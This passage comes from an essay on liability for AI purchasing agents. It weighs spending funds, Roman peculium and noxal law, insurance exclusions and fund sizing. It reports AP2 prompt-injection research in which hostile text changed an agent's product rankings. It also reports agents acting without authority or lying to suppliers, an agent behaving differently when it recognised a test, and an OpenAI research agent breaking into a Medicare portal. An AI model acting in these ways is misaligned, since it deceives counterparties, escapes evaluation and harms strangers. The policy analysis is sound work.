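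An owner who judged these agents only by their losses would choose the one that did almost nothing. Fable's businesses sold steadily, but they were losing money at a rate that would have used up the average one's 1,000 dollars in about sixteen days. No business came close to emptying its fund during the trial. The largest loss on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page was 503 dollars, by a Fable business that printed funeral programmes.

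Faisal reports no incidents like the invoices sent to strangers. The ban on unsolicited messages may have helped, but the models were also newer, so we can't tell which made the difference.

### Text that changes what an agent buys

An AP2 mandate protects a purchase from changes after someone has signed the mandate. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested whether an attacker could influence the agent before the signing. The researchers built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for a user who is present and approves the purchase. They found that simple hostile text could reliably change the agent's behaviour, including how it ranked products and whether it revealed private data.

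The user's approval offers limited protection against a false ranking. The headphones her agent has chosen and their price may both look reasonable to her, and she doesn't see the better pair the agent would have chosen if it had not read the attacker's text.

AP2's next version fixed some of the weaknesses that earlier researchers had found. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv (2026) identified eight high-risk threats in this version. No complete AP2 system was publicly available, so Aviv built test systems with five different designs and demonstrated all eight threats, along with ways to reduce them. If an attacker manipulated what led up to a purchase, the purchase could have valid signatures and still not match the user's wishes. The tests show that these attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a commercial agent. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026)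 proposes a further defence for AP2.

### Which controls would have helped

The agents in these trials failed in three ways. Some used poor judgment while doing what their principals had asked. Others did things their principals had not authorized and would not have authorized if asked. In the remaining cases, a counterparty manipulated the agent. These groups overlap, since an agent that gives discounts to anyone who asks is using poor judgment and is also easy to manipulate.

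The table estimates whether each control would have stopped a particular failure.

| Failure | Group | Spending limit | Payment mandate | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius sold tungsten cubes below cost | Poor judgment | No, but it could buy fewer cubes | No | Only if the person checked sale prices |
| An agent bought a snowboard its user already owned | Poor judgment | No | Only if it excluded snowboards | Probably |
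| Claudius offered to hire a guard | Beyond authority | No | No | Yes, if job offers needed approval |
| Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers | Beyond authority | No | No | Yes, if invoices needed approval |
| GPT-6 Sol kept goods nobody had charged it for | Beyond authority | No | No | Unlikely, since there was no payment to approve |
| GPT-4o's buyers paid a dishonest business | Manipulation | No, but it would cap the loss | Yes, if it named another seller | Probably, if the person knew the right seller |
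| Hostile text changed which product an agent preferred | Manipulation | No | No, if the product fitted the mandate | Only if the person saw the alternatives |

A spending limit would not have prevented any of these failures, though it would have reduced the losses from some of them. A mandate works best against payments to the wrong seller. It does not stop an agent from making job offers, sending invoices or lying, because none of these requires a payment.

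Human approval could have stopped the most failures, but only if it covered the right actions and the reviewer had time to think. Bottleneck Labs' agents used their software tools 27,053 times in three days, or nearly once a minute each on average, so nobody could usefully have approved every step. Requiring approval for the first invoice to a new customer would have been practical, and that alone would probably have exposed Qwen's plan.

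### When an agent should have a general fund

A Roman slave with free administration of his peculium could spend it without asking each time, but could not give it away. Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, did what this rule forbade when it gave an employee a tungsten cube. A Roman owner could have reclaimed the cube because it was still his. A modern shop would have more trouble getting it back if the customer reasonably believed that the agent could give things away, so the shop has to restrict the agent in advance.

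A general fund suits small, frequent purchases where the owner will soon know whether the agent chose well. Packaging is a good example because the shop knows what it normally pays and can switch suppliers the next week. The owner should still occasionally compare the agent's prices with other offers, since the people with weaker agents in Project Deal did not notice they were getting worse deals.

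A fixed list of permitted sellers and goods is safer if a purchase is hard to reverse or if the agent has to read text from sellers nobody has checked. But an agent confined to a list cannot find new suppliers. The shop could compromise by letting its agent spend 9,500 dollars with approved wholesalers and 500 with anyone. If the agent could not buy on credit, a dishonest new seller could take at most 500 dollars.

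Before increasing that 500 dollars, the shop should wait until the agent has a good record in the shop's own business, with the same tools and kinds of seller, rather than rely only on the release of a more capable model. GPT-6 Sol earned about 50 per cent more on Vending-Bench than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

An agent can be free to spend a fund without being free to do everything else a business does. The shop could let its agent choose among packaging suppliers but require a person's approval before it hires anyone, invoices a new customer or signs a contract that lasts more than a month. These decisions are rare enough for a person to consider properly, and any of them could cost more than the fund holds.

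## Harm to strangers and the size of the fund

The shop's agent crashed the florist's website by sending it too many requests while comparing prices. Requiring a person to approve the agent's contracts and invoices would not have helped her, because the agent made no contract or payment. Suppose the crash happened the day before Valentine's Day and cost her $30,000 in sales. If the law makes the shop liable but caps its liability at the agent's $10,000 fund, she bears the remaining $20,000 loss.

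The rules on the peculium are little help with a claim by a stranger who has been harmed. The actio de peculio mainly covered dealings, so the victim of a slave's wrongdoing normally brought a noxal action, which let the owner choose between paying the damages and handing over the slave.

### Paying the damages or handing over the slave

According to Gaius, the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest written laws, provided a noxal action for theft, and a later statute, the lex Aquilia, provided one for damage to property. The praetor added others for robbery and for outrage, which included assaults and insults.

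The owner's right to hand over the slave capped his liability to strangers at the slave's value, regardless of the size of the peculium. If a slave worth 2,000 sesterces carelessly burned down a neighbour's storehouse worth 50,000, the owner could hand over the slave, leaving the neighbour 48,000 sesterces short.

The owner lost this protection if he was to blame. Ulpian held that an owner who knew his slave was going to kill someone was liable in full, as if he had done the killing himself. An owner counted as knowing of a wrong if he was aware of it and could have prevented it but did not.

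The claim also followed the wrongdoer. If the owner sold the slave, the victim sued the buyer, and if the owner freed him, the victim sued the freedman directly. The aediles' edict therefore required sellers to disclose such claims.

Surrender did not always compensate the victim. Gaius accepted that an owner could satisfy the judgment by handing over the body of a slave who had died naturally. Many historians think that surrender originally let the victim take revenge, and that the owner paid to prevent it.

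### Why handing over a copy would pay nobody

A victim who received a living slave could put him to work or sell him, and the owner lost whatever the victim gained. If the shop gave the florist a copy of its purchasing agent, it could keep another copy and lose nothing. The florist could probably rent the same agent for a monthly fee. The shop might not have the right to give her the agent, because the underlying model usually belongs to the company that developed it.

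A court could order the shop to delete every copy. That might prevent another crash, but it would not replace the florist's lost sales.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an ownerless agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software, as courts arrest ships. The court could pay claimants from the capital until it ran out, but the software would raise money only if someone wanted to buy it. Unlike a ship, a program can be copied, and few people would bid for one they could get elsewhere. An agent trained on a firm's private data might sell for a good price, but the sale could reveal the secrets of the firm's customers.

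The rule that liability follows the wrongdoer doesn't suit software either. If the shop sold copies of its agent to ten other businesses after the crash, the Roman rule would let the florist sue all ten, though none of them had done anything to her. It makes more sense to keep the claim against whoever was running the agent at the time of the crash.

### Creditors who never chose the risk

A wholesaler that knows about a 10,000-dollar cap can refuse the order, demand cash, insure the debt or raise its price. If it sees a 2 per cent chance of losing 4,000 dollars, it might add 80 dollars to the bill. The shop then pays for the risk it creates, and can save money by controlling its agent better. Economists call the wholesaler a voluntary creditor. The florist is an involuntary creditor and has no bill to raise.

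She could still partly protect herself by having her website block anyone who sends too many requests and by insuring against lost sales. But her premium would depend on the risk from every program that visits her site. If the shop made its own agent safer, her premium would hardly change, and the shop would receive none of the saving.

Some counterparties are not much better placed than strangers. A customer who buys a 30-dollar vase from an AI sales agent has chosen to deal with the agent, but she will not investigate the fund behind it. Limiting liability to the fund is reasonable when the buyer is a wholesaler with a credit department, but much less so when the buyer is this customer.

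### A precaution that costs 5,000 dollars

People are judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed their incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $10,000 loses the same amount whether he causes $10,000 of harm or $1 million, so he has too little reason to prevent the larger loss. He also has too little reason to buy liability insurance, which would mostly protect other people. A liability cap gives a rich principal the same incentives.

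Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a stranger 1 million dollars of harm. The principal can remove this risk by spending 5,000 dollars a year on testing and access controls. The average harm is 10,000 dollars a year, so the precaution is worth its cost. The table shows what a principal would do if it were liable for any harm, whether or not it was careless, and cared only about its own expenses.

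| Liability cap | Average yearly payment without the precaution | Principal's cheaper choice | Harm left unpaid if the accident happens |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| $10,000 | $100 | Skip the precaution | $990,000 |
| $600,000 | $6,000 | Buy the precaution | No accident |
| None, and the principal has over $1 million | $10,000 | Buy the precaution | No accident |
| None, but the principal has only $200,000 | $2,000 | Skip the precaution | $800,000 |

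The principal buys the precaution if

*reduction in the chance of harm × the most it can lose > cost of the precaution.*

Here the most the principal can lose must exceed 500,000 dollars. The 600,000-dollar cap is therefore high enough, even though it is well below the possible harm. Removing the cap doesn't help if the principal has only 200,000 dollars.

The result changes if the precaution is less effective. Suppose it still costs 5,000 dollars but reduces the risk only from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. It prevents 8,000 dollars of harm on average, so it is still worth buying. But under the 600,000-dollar cap it saves the principal only 4,800 dollars, so the principal skips it.

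A negligence rule, under which the principal pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, would restore the incentive. A principal that took the precaution would escape all liability and save 6,000 dollars. Shavell showed that people with limited assets take proper care in more cases under negligence than under strict liability. But a stranger whom the agent harms despite the precaution would get nothing.

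A low cap also encourages principals to use agents they should not use at all. If this agent earns only 3,000 dollars a year, nobody should run it, because the precaution costs 5,000 and the average harm without it is 10,000. With a 10,000-dollar cap, the principal skips the precaution and still expects to make 2,900 dollars a year.

### The case for unlimited liability

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, who later wrote about the peculium, argued that shareholders should pay for such harm. They accepted limited liability towards lenders and suppliers, who can bargain over it, but not towards the victims of torts (wrongs such as negligence). Under their proposal, if a company with assets of 1 million dollars caused 5 million dollars of harm, its shareholders would owe the remaining 4 million in proportion to their shares,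 so someone with 1 per cent of the shares would owe 40,000 dollars.

Defenders of limited liability had worried that shareholders would need to investigate one another's wealth, in case they had to pay a poorer shareholder's part. Proportional liability removes that need because each shareholder owes only her own part.

Critics raised more practical objections. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that a court would often lack power over shareholders who lived in other states. Joseph Grundfest predicted that the shares of dangerous companies would end up with investors from whom victims could not collect.

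These objections are much weaker for AI agents. The shop is the only owner of its agent's fund, it cannot sell its stake on a stock exchange, and the florist can sue it where it does business. The case for full liability to strangers is therefore stronger for the shop than for a shareholder in a large company. But if the shop is itself a company, its shareholders still have limited liability.

Another objection is that full liability could deter people from using helpful agents. Someone with 1.2 million dollars in savings might not accept even a small chance of losing most of it, however much good the agent did on average. Insurance could solve this if she could buy enough of it at a reasonable price.

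### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent caused harm that no spending limit would have capped. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its timeline on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

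The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, by sending them through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program's files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

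The agent only had to send requests to a web page to do this, so a budget of one dollar would have restrained it no more than a budget of one million. If the server had held patients' records, the harm could have been far greater without the agent spending more. Restricting which websites it could contact might have helped.

The incident also shows how long a fund may have to last. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and e-mailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. If a principal could empty an agent's fund 60 days after its last task, the money could have been gone before the victim knew it had a claim. Katz's register would hold money until the time limit for claims had passed, but only for deals that the agent had recorded, which would not include a break-in.

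A fund also pays only claims that the law recognizes. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The government announced a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It also accepted a recommendation to consider reforming the criminal law, possibly with a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. Such fines should not depend on the size of an agent's fund, since OpenAI could have given its research agent no fund at all.

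### How large a fund should be

The simplest rule is a fixed minimum fund for every agent, say 50,000 dollars. Anyone can check whether an agent meets it, but the sum is too large for an agent that orders a household's groceries and far too small for one that controls a chemical plant. Fixed sums also become outdated. California required drivers to have only 15,000 dollars of liability cover per injured person from 1967 until the end of 2024.

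A fund could instead be a multiple of what the agent spends, such as two months' orders. This suits wholesalers, whose losses depend on how much the agent buys from them. But an agent that buys nothing would need no fund, even though it could still harm strangers.

Lawmakers could also estimate a tail loss, meaning a loss that the agent should only rarely exceed. European insurers have to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200. Under that standard, the agent with a 1 per cent chance of causing 1 million dollars of harm would need the full million. If the fund had to cover all but the worst year in 100, the agent would need no fund, because it causes no harm in the other 99. The result can therefore depend heavily on small changes in the standard or in the estimated risk, which is hard to estimate precisely for a new model without many years of data.

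Compulsory insurance ties up much less money. If 1,000 principals each run such an agent and set aside 1 million dollars, together they lock up 1 billion dollars to cover losses that average 10 million a year. An insurer could cover them all for a premium of about 10,000 dollars each, plus its costs.

The table compares these methods for one such agent, assuming it orders $20,000 of goods a month and the principal has not taken the precaution.

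| Method | Money the principal must provide | Stranger receives after $1 million of harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed minimum of $50,000 | $50,000, held in the fund | $50,000 |
| Two months' orders | $40,000, held in the fund | $40,000 |
| Loss in the worst year in 200 | $1 million, held in the fund | $1 million |
| Compulsory insurance for $1 million | About $10,000 a year, plus the insurer's costs | $1 million |

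A million-dollar fund would also exclude small businesses that would have bought the precaution and caused no harm. Insurance lets them take part, but Shavell pointed out that insurance can make people less careful if the insurer cannot see what they do. If the insurer can check for the precaution, it can charge businesses that have it 10,000 dollars less, and they will spend 5,000 dollars to get the discount. If it has to charge everyone the same, an insured principal has no financial reason to buy the precaution.

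Maritime law shows the danger of capping liability at the value of what remains after an accident. An American statute of 1851 generally lets a shipowner limit its liability to the ship's value after the accident, plus the earnings from that voyage. When the Titanic sank, killing more than 1,500 people, its owner asked American courts to limit the claims to about $92,000, mainly the fares, the freight charges and the value of the surviving lifeboats. Congress later required a larger fund, based on the ship's tonnage, for deaths and injuries if the ship's remaining value was too low.

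Tonnage is a rough measure of how much damage a ship can do. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent is probably what it has permission to access. An agent that can delete a hospital's files needs a much larger fund than one that can only read public prices, even if each spends 500 dollars a month. An agent may exceed its permissions, as OpenAI's did, so this measure works only if the permissions are hard to evade.

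### Insurance and exclusions in late 2026

Businesses could once assume that their ordinary insurance policies covered many losses caused by AI, because the policies did not exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) explains that lawyers call this "silent AI" and that insurers are now ending it, as they earlier ended silent cover for hacking.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from products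 and completed work.

The broadest form defines generative AI as a trained model that can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition would include a purchasing agent that writes e-mails. The exclusion does not affect the wholesaler, since general liability policies do not pay a business's unpaid invoices. It mainly affects people who suffer physical injury or property damage caused by the agent, many of whom will be strangers. The florist's lost sales were probably not covered even before the exclusion, because these policies generally require damage to tangible property.

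Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, according to a lawyer Jergler interviewed. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that an insurer that has filed an exclusion can add it to a policy at a later renewal, which may leave the business little time to find other cover. Some insurers also set a lower limit for AI losses than for other losses, or require businesses to disclose how they use and supervise AI.

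Other kinds of policy vary in how far they cover AI. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of cover for now. Several insurers have put "absolute" AI exclusions into policies that cover directors or claims by employees. A business with four policies may therefore find that each covers part of an AI incident but that together they still leave some of it uncovered.

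Insurers have introduced the exclusions despite few claims. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". He warned that broad exclusions could create confusion. Marsh is paid to arrange insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad, but the lack of claims also makes it hard for insurers to set a price.

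Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy for American businesses, available from 1 January 2027. It covers events such as an AI tool exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or being manipulated. It can repay money the business lost through such events, as well as usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. These payments protect the principal. The policy can also cover other people's claims for discrimination, copyright infringement, bodily injury or property damage, but the florist's lost sales are not clearly any of these.

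The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tries to observe how much care companies take with their AI agents. It combines a safety standard, independent audits that try to make agents fail, and insurance priced according to the results (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained a policy after 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. ElevenLabs did not announce how much the policy would pay, so a stranger could not tell whether it would cover a loss of 10,000 dollars or 10 million.

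Testing gives an insurer a reason to charge careful businesses less. But an agent may behave differently in tests, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it recognized the vending simulation, and a business can change its agent's tools or instructions after the audit.

Businesses that cannot buy insurance may set up a captive, an insurance company they own. Fenwick suggests using one to fill the gaps between other policies. Unless the captive passes some of the risk to outside insurers, a stranger can collect only what the business has put into it. The captive is then much like any other separate fund, and lawmakers who accept captives as compulsory insurance should require them to hold as much money as such a fund.

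### Twenty agents with 10,000 dollars each

A principal could reduce the amount an injured stranger can collect by dividing its work among many agents. Suppose a business replaces one agent that has a fund of 200,000 dollars with twenty agents that each have a separate fund capped at 10,000 dollars. The total is the same, but someone who suffers 200,000 dollars of harm from one of the twenty can collect only 10,000. The business could also give the most dangerous work to the agent with the smallest fund.

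Taxi owners did this with companies. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi alleged that its owner held his taxis through ten companies, each with two cabs and only the legal minimum of 10,000 dollars of insurance per cab. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable, and that if the minimum was too low, the legislature would have to raise it.

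Starting another AI agent is much easier than forming another company, so splitting would be a greater problem with agents than with companies. Lawmakers could let strangers claim against the funds of all the agents a principal runs. Ulpian kept the creditors of a slave's two shops apart because each supplier had given credit to one shop. That reason doesn't apply to the florist, who gave no credit.

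Pooling the twenty funds would still give her no more than 200,000 dollars, less than the 500,000 needed to make the 5,000-dollar precaution worthwhile. It would be better to set the required amount for the principal's whole operation and to count companies under common ownership together, since the business could otherwise place each agent in a separate company.

### Copies that fail together

Insurance is cheap when accidents are independent. If each of the 1,000 insured agents has a separate 1 per cent chance of an accident each year, the insurer expects about ten claims a year. Fewer than one year in 500 would bring more than twenty claims, so 20 million dollars would nearly always be enough.

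Suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a faulty update makes them all fail together. The average loss is still 10 million dollars a year. But in a year with a faulty update, claims come to 1 billion dollars, and the 20 million dollar fund pays two cents on the dollar. Lyons gives a similar example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective products before anyone noticed.

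Insurers could limit how many agents they cover on any one model, or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but neither measure would prevent the faulty update. The model's developer could test the update before release, so there is a good argument for making developers pay part of these losses and hold capital to cover their share. The shops would still need cover for harm caused by their own instructions.

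The payout may also depend on how the policy counts claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan note that when an AI tool repeats an error, it can be unclear whether the losses are one claim or many. Suppose a policy pays up to 1 million dollars per claim, after a deductible of 25,000 dollars that the business bears itself, and has no overall limit. The effect depends on the size of the individual losses:

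| Losses from one repeated error | Insurer pays if they are one claim | Insurer pays if they are separate claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 losses of $20,000 | $1 million | $0 |
| 10 losses of $500,000 | $1 million | $4.75 million |

The Romans had a related problem when several slaves committed a theft together. The owner might have had to pay the full penalty for each thief or surrender them all, and Ulpian feared that this could ruin the owner. The praetor let an owner who had not known of the theft keep his slaves by paying only what one free thief would have owed. This was tolerable because the slaves had stolen the goods only once, however many of them took part. If a thousand copies of an agent each harm a different person, they cause a thousand losses, and the same rule would leave most victims unpaid.

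### When the cap should not apply

A cap should not protect a principal from its own fraud. The shop should pay in full if it tells its agent to lie about the fund, and it should have to return anything it withdraws from the fund to avoid paying claimants. Liability is harder to assign when an agent lies without instructions, as GPT-6 Sol did to its suppliers, because the shop may not have intended to deceive anyone. But if the shop learns of the lies and keeps the agent running, it is reasonable to treat further lies as the shop's own.

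The principal should also give up whatever it gains from the agent's wrongdoing. If the agent copies a competitor's confidential price list and saves the shop 40,000 dollars, a 10,000-dollar cap would leave the shop 30,000 dollars better off. Gaius's rule on what a slave had spent for his owner would prevent this by making the shop liable up to its gain. The rule does little to help the florist, because the shop gained nothing from crashing her website.

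Physical injury is another common exception. Under English law, a business cannot use a contract term to exclude its liability for negligently causing death or injury. Katz's scheme had a similar exception for dangerous goods. But an exception limited to physical injury treats a broken arm differently from the loss of a business, though neither victim agreed to the risk. It would be more consistent to let every stranger recover in full and apply the cap only to counterparties who could have checked the fund. If lawmakers want a limit for strangers, so that insurers know the most they might have to pay, it should be high enough to give principals a reason to take worthwhile precautions.

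Negligent supervision is the exception most likely to leave the cap with little effect, since a claimant can nearly always say that someone should have watched the agent more closely. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the average harm it would prevent. By that test, a principal that refuses to spend 5,000 dollars to prevent 10,000 dollars of average harm is negligent. If negligence removed the cap, the principal would face the full million without the precaution, so it would buy it, provided it had enough assets to lose. The cap would then protect only careful principals, and it would be less useful to them because they would still have to prove in court that they had been careful.

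Lawmakers could instead remove the cap only if the principal knew of the danger and could have prevented the harm, as Ulpian did for slave-owners. This rule is easier to predict, but it rewards principals for not checking what their agents do. The law could therefore treat a principal as knowing whatever its ordinary records would have shown. If the shop's logs recorded 50,000 requests to the florist's website in an hour, the shop could not keep its cap by saying that nobody had read the logs.
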